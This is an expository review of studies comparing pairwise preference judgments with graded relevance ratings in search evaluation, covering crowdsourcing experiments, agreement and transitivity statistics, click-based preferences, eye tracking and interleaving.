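Standard measures of search quality require grades. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG), for example, gives each result 2^grade − 1 points and divides them by a number that grows with its rank, so that results near the top count most. A grade of 2 is therefore worth three points and a grade of 1 is worth one, but the assessors' judgments don't show that one page of grade 2 is as useful as three of grade 1. *Measuring Retrieval Effectiveness Based on User Preference of Documents* (Yao, 1995) had proposed a measure that avoids this problem by using only the order of the documents. It calculates the distance between the user's ranking and the engine's ranking.

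Carterette and colleagues proposed a simpler measure called precision of preferences, or ppref, which is the share of assessors' preferences that the engine's ranking matches. If an assessor prefers page A to page B, the ranking matches when it places A higher. A pair doesn't count if the engine returned neither page. A weighted version gives more credit for pairs near the top. The researchers computed both measures from inferred preferences so that differences between assessors would not affect the comparison with DCG. The same engine scored higher on both DCG and ppref 87 percent of the time.

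Carterette and Bennett, in *Evaluation Measures for Preference Judgments*, extended the measure to the top k results. A ranking of the top five among 50 pages orders 235 of the 1,225 pairs, since it places each of the five above those ranked after it and above the other 45 pages. Precision is the share of those 235 pairs that match the assessors' preferences. Recall is the share of all the assessors' stated preferences that the ranking matches. Tied pairs are excluded from both measures.

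They tried the measures on 58 search systems and 50 topics from a 2005 evaluation. Each topic had an average of 906 ratings, from which they inferred an average of 142,435 preferences. They deleted 99.4 percent of these preferences at random, leaving about 900 per topic, and the measures still ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Rank correlations with the full data were between 0.86 and 0.98. This suggests that researchers need no more comparisons than ratings to rank search systems. But the preferences were perfectly transitive because they all came from ratings, and real comparisons would contain some contradictions.

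Real preference judgments were scarce at the time, so Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle (2008), in *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments*, collected some for 50 topics with 50 web pages each. They assumed that assessors are transitive when choosing pairs, and they published 50 judgments per topic, from which users can reconstruct the preferences for all 1,225 pairs. The collection therefore can't be used to test transitivity. One of the researchers also corrected obvious errors, and the researchers acknowledge that making so many comparisons can be tiring and that fatigue may have added noise.

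The same paper reports an initial test of whether preferences train better ranking algorithms. An algorithm trained on the preferences ordered 60.0 percent of pairs correctly in its top ten, compared with 58.4 percent for one trained only on whether a page was "Bad" and 48.4 percent for a random ranking. The advantage is small, and the test favored preferences because the competing labels had only two grades and the researchers scored both algorithms against preferences.

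### Fewer pairs, or larger sets

Several researchers tried to rank items with fewer comparisons than a full sort needs. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that far fewer than n log₂ n comparisons are enough if each item is a point in a space with few dimensions and people rank items by their distance from an ideal point.

Radinsky (2011), in *Ranking From Pairs and Triplets*, described a method that makes no such assumption. It chooses each pair in the light of earlier answers and reaches an almost perfect order with a number of comparisons proportional to n times a power of log n. Ailon (2012), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, gives a precise bound that holds even if the answers are not transitive. The number of comparisons is at most proportional to

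n·(log n)⁵ / ε⁶

where ε is the acceptable amount of extra disagreement with the answers, as a fraction of the disagreement that even the best possible order would have.

Even with ε = 1, natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, the bound is below the total number of pairs only for lists of about a million items or more. It therefore does not guarantee that a search assessor with 50 pages could make fewer comparisons than there are pairs.

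Radinsky also compared people's answers about single results with their answers about pairs. Neither could be deduced from the other, because seeing results together changed how people judged them. She concluded that pairwise judgments are more accurate for ranking because they relate directly to it. That is a reason to expect comparisons to suit ranking better, but it isn't a measurement of accuracy against a known correct order.

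In *Select-the-Best-Ones* (2011), Song, Guo and colleagues had assessors repeatedly pick the best of the remaining pages instead of judging pairs. Compared with pairwise judging, this halved the labeling time, raised agreement from 95 to 99 percent, and halved the number of pairs whose order conflicted with experts' judgments. Both relative methods let people distinguish about one more degree of relevance than ratings did. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing pages together, whether in pairs or larger groups. However, looking through all the remaining pages is practical only for short lists.

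Another way to save effort is to order only the best results, since few users look further. In *Top-k Learning to Rank* (2012), Niu, Guo and colleagues asked assessors to find and order the ten best of 50 pages. The assessor starts with ten random pages and identifies the worst, then compares each remaining page with the current worst of the ten. If the new page is worse, the assessor discards it after that single comparison. If it is better, it replaces the worst page, and a few more comparisons identify the new worst. At the end, the assessor sorts the final ten.

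Five trained graduate students used this method and a five-point scale on 50 queries. A comparison took 5.51 seconds on average and a rating took 13.87, but each query needed about 143 comparisons or 50 ratings. Judging a query therefore took 13.1 minutes with comparisons and 11.8 with ratings. At the same speed, even the most efficient full sort would have taken nearly 20 minutes per query, and judging all 1,225 pairs would have taken almost two hours.

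Agreement was 74.5 percent for the top-ten method and 54.7 percent for preferences inferred from the ratings. This 20-point gap is misleading because the top-ten method leaves the other 40 pages unordered. As a result, 780 of the 1,225 pairs are ties by design, and two assessors agree on such a pair whenever both leave out the same two pages. Correcting for chance gives kappas of about 0.51 for the top-ten method and 0.29 for the ratings. Among pairs that both assessors put in a definite order, agreement was 89.7 percent with the top-ten method and 83.1 percent with ratings. This advantage is much smaller but still statistically significant, and it again depends heavily on how ties are treated.

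### Grades first, then comparisons

Clarke and colleagues combined the two formats in 2020. They started from the 29,350 ratings in the 2019 question-answering evaluation and used comparisons only to order the best answers to each of 173 questions. Ratings can separate answers of very different quality with little effort, so comparisons can be reserved for answers of nearly equal quality, where they are most informative.

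For each question, they took all the answers with the top grade and added answers with lower grades until they had at least five candidates, for a total of 2,673 across all questions. They calculated that a reliable assessor could find and order the top five for every question with at most 5,429 comparisons, which would add 18.5 percent to the number of judgments made for the ratings.

The comparisons were slow, however. The researchers themselves picked the best answer to each question in a knockout tournament, and they estimate that the 2,498 judgments this required took about 27 hours. That is 39 seconds per comparison, about 14 times the median in the 2008 experiment. The tasks differ, since the 2008 assessors glanced at web pages and these researchers read passages closely. Still, the gap suggests that the 2008 times shouldn't be used to estimate how long comparisons between good answers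 will take, because the differences are small and the assessor has to read everything.

They also paid crowd workers $3,879.60, including fees and pilot work, for 15,349 comparisons to find the top five for each question. To use the results, they measured how similar each system's ranking was to the ideal one. Their measure, called compatibility, looks at the first i results of each ranking, finds the share they have in common, and averages this share over all depths with less weight on greater depths:

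(1 − p) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · (shared results in the top i) / i

A lower p puts more weight on the first few results. If several ideal rankings are equally good, the system gets its score from the one it resembles most.

Compatibility computed from the grades alone separated 71.0 percent of all system pairs at the 5 percent significance level, uncorrected for multiple tests. Adding the workers' top five raised this to 76.5 percent. Since the measure stayed the same, the gain comes from the new labels. One system that used BERT, a neural language model, scored 15 percent higher than the best traditional system on a standard graded measure, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). With compatibility and the new labels, its score was 97 percent higher (p < 10⁻⁶). These results show that preferences make differences between systems easier to detect, but not that users would notice the same differences.

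It is also somewhat unclear whose preferences the top five represent. The crowd and the researchers chose the same best answer for only 63 questions (36 percent), although the researchers' choice was in the crowd's top five for 82 percent. The workers seemed to prefer more direct answers and have less patience with long passages.

Clarke and colleagues were surprised that preferences had not yet become standard in search evaluation. They identified the main criticisms as the number of judgments required and the lack of accepted measures. Work on reducing the number of judgments has continued. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2022) connects preference judging to dueling bandits, a class of problems in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses two options to compare and learns only which one won.

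## Crowdsourcing experiments

Trained assessors know what a search company or an evaluation requires. Crowd workers get a paragraph of instructions, and they have good reason to work fast because they earn a few cents per task. If comparisons are easier than ratings to answer well without training, they should help crowd workers more than they help experts.

### Trained judges, crowd workers and clicks

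Kazai, Yilmaz and colleagues (2013), in *User intent and assessor disagreement in web search evaluation*, collected ratings and comparisons of search results from trained judges and crowd workers and checked them against the clicks of search users. The comparisons allowed ties. Hui and Berberich, summarizing the results, report a Fleiss' kappa for comparisons of 0.54 among trained judges and 0.24 among crowd workers. As measured by clicks, comparisons raised the quality of the crowd's judgments close to that of the trained judges. Kazai and colleagues therefore recommended comparisons especially for crowdsourcing.

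The crowd workers agreed with one another far less than the trained judges did, but their judgments matched users' behavior almost as well. This is possible because trained judges work from shared guidelines, which make them agree with one another whether or not users would agree with the guidelines.

Clicks are a useful outside check because neither group of judges can influence them. But they are imperfect, because users click on a result after seeing only its title and a short extract, and are more likely to notice results near the top. Kazai and colleagues also measured individual answers, while most researchers who use crowd labels take a vote among several workers.

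### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues tested the formats on a wider range of tasks, most of which had true answers. In each of seven experiments, they randomly assigned 100 workers to give either ratings or comparisons, and paid everyone 20 cents regardless of format. Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95 percent. For the questions about distances between American cities, they also had to be in the United States.

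Some workers typed in a number for each item, such as a person's age or the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. To compare the formats, the researchers inferred preferences from the ratings by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same worker was higher. A tie counted as half an error.

This setup is fair because it counts pairs in both formats. The same person also gives both ratings in a pair within a short time, so the rater's harshness and any slow drift in how they use the scale mostly cancel out. Any remaining advantage for comparisons must come from something else, such as ties or the difficulty of putting an impression into numbers.

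The table orders the tasks by the gap in error. For taglines and image relevance, which have no true answers, "error" is the rate of disagreement between workers. The times are medians for a worker's whole task.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
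| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparisons had a lower error than ratings in all seven tasks, but the size of the advantage varied widely. For city distances, the order inferred from ratings was hardly better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time, while direct comparisons were wrong one time in six. For taglines, the two formats were practically equal.

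Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, because each format produced only about 200 to 400 answers in most tasks. If all answers were independent, the gap would be about nine standard errors for city distances and nearly three for piano notes, but only a little over one for ages and for spelling. The real uncertainty is larger, because each worker gave several answers. Still, all seven gaps point the same way.

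Paying the same for both versions may have hurt the ratings. For 20 cents, a typical worker spent about five minutes rating city distances or under a minute and a half comparing them. Rating spelling took almost nine minutes. Workers who find a task badly paid may start to guess, and the two tasks with the worst ratings were also those where raters earned the least per minute relative to comparers.

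The gaps are small in the two tasks most like judging the quality of a text or a search result. Distances, areas and pitches are measured in units that many people use badly. Someone can know that Boston is farther from Miami than from Chicago without knowing the mileage. A labeler who rates a tagline from 0 to 10 doesn't have to know a unit, so there is less error for a comparison to remove.

### Half as many answers

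The two groups did different amounts of work, so the times in the table may exaggerate how much faster comparisons are. If each item appears in only one pair, a worker gives five answers to compare ten photographs and ten to rate them. Shah and colleagues describe comparisons as typically faster to collect.

Later published counts confirm this. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed six of the seven tasks and listed the number of answers in each. The age task had ten photographs, with 225 direct comparisons and 275 preferences inferred from consecutive ratings. The comparisons and inferred preferences total 500, or five for each of 100 workers. The totals for city distances, images, taglines and piano notes also fit 100 workers who each covered every item once, and the total for spelling fits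 97.

Dividing each median by the number of answers gives the time per answer:

| Task | Items | Answers per comparer | Time per comparison | Time per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 16 | 8 | 10.5 s | 19.1 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 4 | 36.0 s | 65.6 s |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 5 | 6.2 s | 7.0 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 5 | 13.2 s | 13.4 s |
| Relevance of images | 20 | 10 | 10.5 s | 9.3 s |
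| Advertising taglines | 10 | 5 | 50.2 s | 34.2 s |

Rastogi and colleagues left out the circles. The number of comparisons is unclear because the task had 25 questions, which don't divide evenly into pairs.

Comparisons were clearly faster per answer than ratings in only two tasks, where raters had to recall a mileage or count errors. They took about the same time as ratings for ages and piano notes, slightly longer for images, and almost 50% longer for taglines, the one task that asked people to judge the quality of writing.

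For taglines, the small gain in agreement doesn't make up for the extra time. The conversion used earlier for the Microsoft data, which assumes that all pairs are equally hard, puts the noise in one comparison at about 1.3 times the noise in one rating. At that ratio, a single comparison beats two ratings, but comparisons lose once a researcher pools many answers. For pooled comparisons to win at this gap in quality, the ratio would have to be below about 0.96, or about 1.12 after allowing for the time each format takes. A researcher with a fixed number of paid hours who wanted to know how good the taglines were would probably have done better with ratings.

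### What five workers can estimate

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each format recovers the true values when a researcher combines several workers' answers, because time per answer isn't the best measure for judging the final estimate. They drew five workers at random from each group, fitted Thurstone's Case V to the comparisons and the corresponding model to the ratings, and repeated this 100 times. For the comparisons, they chose the noise level that best predicted held-out answers.

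They did this for spelling, city distances and piano notes. The other tasks were unsuitable because two had no true answers, the circles differed from worker to worker, and the comparisons of photographs did not link all the photographs together.

Comparisons can't recover values in units such as miles or hertz, so the researchers rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1. They then computed the average squared error per item and Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 1 means a perfect order, and random guessing would give 0 on average.

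| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Tau, comparisons | Tau, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave lower squared error than ratings for distances and piano notes, while ratings gave slightly lower squared error for spelling. Only the difference for distances is clear. The spelling result is effectively a tie, since the standard deviation of the squared error across samples of workers was 0.122 for comparisons and 0.207 for ratings. The difference for piano notes is also small relative to a standard deviation of about 0.3. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

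This is better evidence for comparisons than the error rates for single answers, because five comparers produced an equal or better estimate with only half as many answers as five raters and in much less time. At the median speeds, five people needed about 7 minutes to compare the city distances and 25 minutes to rate them. For spelling, the totals were 12 and 44 minutes. Workers earned the same for either task, so the researchers saved no money, but they could have offered less for the shorter one.

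The analysis puts ratings at a disadvantage by averaging the raw numbers for each item, because one wild guess can badly distort an average of five. A median would be less sensitive to such guesses, and standardizing each worker's ratings would remove differences in how people use the scale. The 100 draws also come from the same pool of about 50 people per format, so they don't measure how much the results would change with a new pool.

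The theorems in the same paper are too loose to determine which format should do better here. The results vary so much between tasks, from taglines to city distances, that a result for one task is little guide to another. This supports the researchers' advice to run a pilot study first.

### Do the formats give different orders?

Rastogi and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, asked whether direct comparisons follow the same pattern as preferences inferred from ratings. If people form a score for each item and then compare the scores, the share of workers who rank one item above another should be the same in both formats, apart from chance.

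Their test measures how much these shares differ for each pair. To find out how large a difference chance alone would produce, they pooled the answers, then repeatedly reassigned them to the two formats at random and recalculated the difference. The test requires no assumption about how quality affects choices, so it doesn't depend on Thurstone's or the Bradley-Terry model.

The test, run on all 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 inferred ones together, rejected the hypothesis that the formats give the same pattern (p = 0.003). This supports the view that comparing two items directly is a different mental task from scoring each and subtracting. But the test doesn't show which format is closer to the truth.

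Task by task, only the ages gave a p-value below 0.05:

| Task | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ages from photographs | 0.001 |
| Advertising taglines | 0.083 |
| Relevance of images | 0.187 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.514 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.657 |
| Distances between cities | 0.750 |

Rastogi and colleagues note that the more subjective tasks have lower p-values, and they take this as a sign that the formats differ more when people judge subjective things. This reading is doubtful because a p-value also depends on the number of answers per pair. Shah and colleagues report that the 225 comparisons of photographs didn't link all ten photographs. Random pairs would almost certainly have linked them, so the photographs must have appeared in just a few fixed pairs. Each pair therefore had many answers, which makes even a modest difference easy to detect.

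The p-value for city distances is hard to reconcile with the original error rates of 17 percent for comparisons and 46 percent for inferred preferences. With error rates that far apart, the two formats should give very different shares for most pairs, and around 400 answers per format should normally be enough to detect the difference. Either the test had less power on these data than it appears, or the two analyses differ in some way. The gap in error rates is the most striking result in the study, but it needs to be replicated before readers can rely on it much.

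### Strict and weak preferences

Hui and Berberich asked whether it matters if workers comparing search results can answer that two documents are equally good. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored this question. Kazai and colleagues had allowed ties and the Microsoft researchers had not, but later papers treated the two kinds of preference as interchangeable.

They used queries and pages from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation for which trained assessors grade web pages. They picked 12 pages for each of 12 queries, four graded non-relevant, four relevant and four highly relevant, which gave 144 pages to rate and 792 pairs to compare. Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing website, also saw a description of what the searcher wanted. The assessors in the Microsoft experiment mostly had to guess this from a vague query, so there should be less honest disagreement about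 what the TREC queries mean.

The table gives the main results. The agreement rates are approximate and follow from the kappas and the share of each answer.

| | Ratings (three grades) | Strict preferences | Weak preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa between workers | 0.170 | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between two workers | 46% | 75% | 51% |
| Transitive triples | – | 96% | 75% |
| Average time to decide | 2.6 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 s |
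| Average time including reading | 24.2 s | 34.2 s | 32.4 s |
| Total cost | $9.36 | $62.10 | $76.80 |

Labelers agreed significantly more on strict preferences than on ratings or weak preferences. The difference between weak preferences and ratings was not significant (p = 0.31). When the two relevant grades were merged, ratings had a slightly higher kappa (0.269) than weak preferences.

Part of the gap between strict preferences and ratings again comes from measuring agreement on pairs instead of grades. If the ratings' kappa rose as it did in the Microsoft data, from 0.24 to 0.37, strict preferences would still be well ahead, but weak preferences would fall behind the ratings.

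### Why a tie option costs agreement

Hui and Berberich traced the disagreement to ties by merging answers in the weak-preference data. Kappa was 0.247 when they counted every tie as "A is better" and 0.266 when they counted every tie as "B is better", both close to the original 0.253. But when they merged A and B, leaving only the question of whether the two documents were equivalent, kappa fell to 0.073, which means workers agreed on which pairs were ties barely more often than they would have by chance.

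This makes sense in Thurstone's model, where a worker perceives some difference in quality between two documents and calls it a tie if the difference is smaller than a threshold t. The model doesn't specify t, and neither did the instructions. Suppose two workers both think that A is better by half a grade. One has a threshold of a quarter of a grade and answers "A", while the other has a threshold of a full grade and answers "equivalent". They disagree even though they perceive the same difference, and both would choose A if they had to choose.

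A tie option brings back one of the problems of a rating scale, because a labeler's harshness cancels out in a strict comparison but their threshold for calling a tie doesn't. Decisions on weak preferences took slightly longer on average, though this difference could be due to chance.

Part of the drop in kappa comes from the measure, which counts a near miss, such as "A" against "equivalent", as a full disagreement. A weighted kappa would probably show a smaller drop. The workers who could choose ties also had less practice. Judging from the published totals, nearly 150 people made the weak comparisons, with an average of 20 answers each, while about 50 made the strict ones, with an average of 55.

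Individual workers disagreed about when to call a tie, but a vote among three of them still separated close pairs from distant ones to some extent. TREC's assessors had given both documents the same grade in 216 of the 792 pairs. The workers' votes came out as a tie in 60 percent of those pairs, compared with 31 percent of the pairs with different grades.

On the other 576 pairs, the workers' votes matched TREC's order 81 percent of the time with strict preferences. With weak preferences, they matched it in 62 percent of pairs, reversed it in 7 percent and gave a tie in 31 percent. The weak votes therefore matched TREC's order in 90 percent of the pairs where they picked a winner. If the strict votes were as accurate on those pairs, they must have matched it in a little over 60 percent of the pairs that the other group called ties.

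Workers who see no clear difference still pick the right answer more often than chance when they have to choose. A tie option loses this information, but it also keeps the less reliable answers out of the data. A researcher who collects many answers and fits a model can use answers that are right 60 percent of the time, while one who takes each answer at face value may prefer fewer, more reliable answers.

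Training may reduce the disagreement that a tie option adds. The trained judges of Kazai and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.54 with a tie option, about the same as the 0.55 of the Microsoft assessors without one. Among crowd workers, kappa was about 0.25 with ties and 0.50 without. These figures come from different studies with different pages, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people who train together could plausibly learn to agree on when to call a tie.

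### Transitivity among strangers

The 99 percent transitivity of the Microsoft assessors measured how consistent each assessor's own judgments were. Hui and Berberich could test transitivity only across workers, so they checked it in the majority votes, using all 220 sets of three documents for each query.

With strict preferences, 96 percent of these triples were transitive on average, and at least 91 percent were for every query. Random answers would be transitive 75 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns form a cycle. A researcher can therefore sort documents by strict crowd votes with few contradictions, at least when the documents are as varied as these.

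With weak preferences, only 75 percent of triples were transitive. Random answers with the same share of ties would reach about 45 percent, so the votes were still far from random. The failures depend on the number of ties in the triple:

| Triples of weak preferences | Transitive |
|---|---|
| No ties | 98% |
| One tie | 90% |
| Two or three ties | 32% |

When there were no ties, weak preferences were as transitive as strict ones. Chains of ties cause the problem. If A ties with B and B ties with C, transitivity requires A to tie with C. But if A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, the two small differences can add up to one that people notice. These answers are reasonable, so quality control would not remove them. A sorting procedure therefore can't infer a tie between A and C from the other two ties and loses part of the saving that makes comparisons affordable.

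### Accuracy, time and money

Hui and Berberich measured accuracy by converting the crowd's ratings and TREC's grades into preferences and checking how often the crowd's preferences matched TREC's. Ratings matched on 53 percent of pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.28) and weak preferences on 61 percent (0.42), a statistically significant advantage for weak preferences (p = 0.015). This is the fairest comparison in the study because both methods allowed ties. Weak preferences did not, however, clearly improve agreement between workers.

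For strict preferences, the calculation requires an assumption about the 216 pairs that TREC left tied. If workers would have matched the assessors' unknown preferences on half of those pairs, as expected by chance, overall agreement is 74 percent and kappa is 0.53. If they would have matched on 80 percent, about the same as on the other pairs, agreement is 81 percent and kappa is 0.63. The lower assumption is safer because documents with the same grade are usually harder to tell apart.

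Hui and Berberich conclude that strict preferences from the crowd agree with TREC about as well as trained judges agree with one another, since the Microsoft assessors agreed on 74.5 percent of pairs. This doesn't show that a single crowd worker is as good as a trained assessor, because a vote among at least three workers should be more reliable than one person's answer. The researchers had also excluded workers who often disagreed with TREC on the test questions, which raises the agreement in every format.

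The results on speed are less favorable to comparisons. The researchers recorded when a worker started reading, when they clicked a button to reveal the possible answers, and when they chose one. Workers decided 0.8 seconds faster on strict preferences than on ratings, which just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). But a worker can decide while still reading, so the time after the click may leave out most of the thinking. The difference is also small compared with the reading time, which was more than 20 seconds.

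Over the whole task, a strict comparison took about 1.4 times as long as a rating. The crowd workers may have had to read two new documents for each comparison, whereas the Microsoft assessors usually had one familiar page on the screen. The crowd workers still spent less time per document when comparing than when rating, about 17 seconds instead of 24.

That saving is far too small to offset the number of pairs. At these average times, one worker would need about 5 minutes to rate the 12 pages for a query and 38 minutes to compare all 66 pairs. A sorting procedure with about 30 comparisons would take 17 minutes. Comparing every pair cost 6.6 times as much as rating every page. At the same price per pair, sorting would have cost about $28 in total, or three times as much as the ratings.

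Comparisons are worth the extra cost only if they improve accuracy more than spending the same money on additional ratings would. For the price of sorting, the researchers could have collected three times as many ratings per page and averaged them, but they didn't test this. The averages would have fewer ties and less random error, which might have closed much of the gap in accuracy.

### A finer scale instead of comparisons

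If ratings do worse than comparisons mainly because a coarse scale leaves many items tied, a finer scale is an obvious alternative. Magnitude estimation, a technique psychologists developed to measure sensations such as loudness, lets labelers give an item any positive number, as long as the ratios between numbers reflect the ratios between their impressions. A document that seems twice as relevant as the last one gets twice its number. Labelers can always choose a number between two they have already used, or one higher than any they have given so far.

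People choose very different ranges, so researchers have to put the numbers on a common scale. One way is to divide each person's numbers by the geometric mean of that person's numbers. If one worker gives three documents 10, 20 and 40 and another gives them 100, 200 and 400, the geometric means are 20 and 200, and both sets become 0.5, 1 and 2. As with standardized ratings, this works only if everyone judges a similar mix of documents.

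Search researchers tested the method on 18 TREC topics, collecting more than 50,000 estimates from crowd workers. The estimates generally put documents in the same order as expert assessors' grades. This suggests that untrained people can use an open-ended scale sensibly. It doesn't show that they are more accurate than people who make comparisons, because the experts' grades provide no check on finer distinctions within a grade.

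Magnitude estimation removes ties and the upper limit of the scale, but a labeler's standards can still drift, and each number can still depend on the one before it. The method encourages labelers to judge each document against the last, which makes it partly a comparison, although they have to remember the earlier document instead of seeing it on the screen.

In *Pairwise Crowd Judgments*, Yang, Moffat and Turpin (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of documents and had them judge which document was better, how relevant each one was, and the ratio between them. They aimed to reduce ties and make judgments more consistent. They converted all three kinds of judgment into numerical scores and compared these with two earlier sets of expert grades and with magnitude estimates. A design like this can help separate the effect of seeing two documents together from the effect of the form of the answer,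 which most of the earlier experiments mix. If ratings improve as much as preferences do when both documents are on the screen, the benefit comes from seeing them together.

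## Observations from working search engines

Search engine users judge results without being asked, by clicking on some and passing over others, and the company can record these choices at almost no cost. In the early 2000s, search researchers started using clicks as labels. They found clicks hard to interpret as ratings but easier to interpret as comparisons.

### A click as a preference

*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) rejects the simplest reading of a click, that it is a vote for the page, partly because of data from an earlier search engine at Carnegie Mellon University. That engine had used three ranking methods that people judged to be clearly different in quality, but over about 1,400 queries the average position of the clicks was nearly the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users rarely look far down a list and click on whatever seems most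 promising near the top, so a poor ranking gets clicks too.

Joachims proposed reading a click as a preference for the clicked result over every higher-ranked result that the user skipped. In his example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. The click on 3 implies that the user prefers it to 2, and the click on 7 implies that the user prefers it to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on 1 implies no preference, because there was no higher-ranked result to skip.

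This rule discards a lot of data, but it partly protects against position bias, the tendency to click on results because they are ranked high. Someone who clicks on result 7 has passed over higher results, so a preference for high positions can't explain the choice. However, every preference the rule produces contradicts the engine's order, so an algorithm could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. Joachims also required each clicked page to rank above 50 random pages from the candidate set, which he said kept the new ranking somewhat close to the original ones.

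He then trained a function to score pages. It multiplies features of a page and query, such as the page's rank in Google, by a set of weights w. For each preference for page i over page j, the training procedure looks for weights such that

w·Φ(q, dᵢ) ≥ w·Φ(q, dⱼ) + 1 − ξ

where Φ(q, d) is the list of features and ξ ≥ 0 is a shortfall that the procedure tries to keep small. The preferred page should therefore score at least one point higher. As with a reward model fitted to comparisons, the data contain only preferences but the result is a score for every item.

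### What users look at before they click

The rule assumes that a user who clicks on result 3 has seen result 2 and rejected it. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, checked this with an eye tracker. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and got usable eye data from 29. A second phase had 22 students, 16 with usable eye data. Some saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed.

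The assumption that users look at the results above the one they click was mostly right. Before clicking on result 3, users had looked at result 2 in 83 percent of cases and at result 1 in 74 percent, but before clicking on result 5, they had looked at result 1 in only 55 percent. The true figures are probably a little higher, because the eye tracker sometimes missed even the result that the user clicked on. Still, users never saw some of the results they appeared to skip.

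The study also found strong position bias. Users looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. In the second phase, judges considered the second result better than the first on 56 results pages. Users clicked only the first result on 15 of these pages and only the second on 9. Clicks also depended on the other results. Users clicked less relevant results when the list was in reverse order, so a click doesn't show that a page meets any fixed standard of relevance.

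Five judges ranked the results by how promising they looked, with ties allowed. The table shows the accuracy of preferences inferred from clicks, measured as how often they matched the judges' preferences. The first two columns use judgments of the title and extract on the results page, and the last uses judgments of the full web page.

| Inferred preference | Phase 1, extracts | Phase 2, extracts | Phase 2, full pages |
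|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked result over skipped results above it | 80.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| Last clicked result over skipped results above it | 83.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Later click over earlier click | 67.2% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Clicked result over unclicked result just below it | 84.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| One judge against another | 89.5% | 82.5% | 86.4% |

Joachims's original rule came fairly close to the agreement between judges. The last of the four click rules looks just as good in the first phase, but it mostly confirms Google's order, which was already better than chance. Joachims and colleagues calculated that a user who always clicked on the first result would score 62.4 percent under that rule. By the same reasoning, a user who always clicked on the second result would score only 37.6 percent under the original rule, so its 80.8 percent is more impressive than a comparison with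 50 percent suggests. In the reversed lists, Google's original order instead raises the original rule's score somewhat.

All these figures exclude pairs that a judge considered tied, which makes the task easier. They also don't compare preferences with ratings. The researchers had good reasons to distrust clicks as ratings, but they didn't measure how accurate clicks are as ratings on the same scale.

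The researchers had the judges order the results rather than grade them, because people had been shown to make relative decisions "more reliably than absolute judgments for many tasks". They cited a page of a 2000 textbook by Belew for this claim. So by 2005 search researchers were treating the advantage of comparisons as established, three years before Carterette and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of whether it held for search assessors.

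In a longer study, Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that when a user rewords a query several times in one search, preferences inferred from clicks are also accurate between results from different queries.

### Two result lists side by side

Thomas and Hawking (2006) asked searchers directly which results they preferred. Their tool looked like an ordinary search page but showed the results of different search engines in side-by-side panels, and it also recorded what the searcher did. They used it to compare web search engines in four experiments and looked for biases in the method.

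The main attraction of observing a working search engine is that searchers judge the results for their own needs, at the moment they have them. Nobody has to guess what a vague query means, as the Microsoft assessors had to.

These judgments are explicit comparisons, so they are closer to paid labeling than clicks are. But searchers compare whole lists, so a preference for the left panel doesn't show which of its results made the difference. The preference may also partly reflect a habit of reading the left side first. Nor do these choices show whether the same searchers would have been less consistent rating each list on its own.

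### Interleaving

Interleaving compares two rankings without asking the user anything. The search engine merges them into one list that looks like any other, and the researcher uses the clicks to decide which ranking did better. Joachims used an early version in 2002. His merged list always contains nearly equal numbers of results from the top of each ranking, however far down the user reads. Here are the first seven results in his example:

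| Position in merged list | Page | Rank in A | Rank in B | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kernel Machines | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Support Vector Machine | 8 | 2 | |
| 3 | SVM-Light | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | An introduction | – | 3 | |
| 5 | List of references | 3 | – | |
| 6 | Mailing-list archives | – | 4 | |
| 7 | Demonstration program | 4 | – | Yes |

A user who reads to position 7 has seen the top four results of both rankings. This user clicked three of A's top four but only one of B's, so A wins this query. The researcher repeats this over many queries and tests whether one ranking wins significantly more often.

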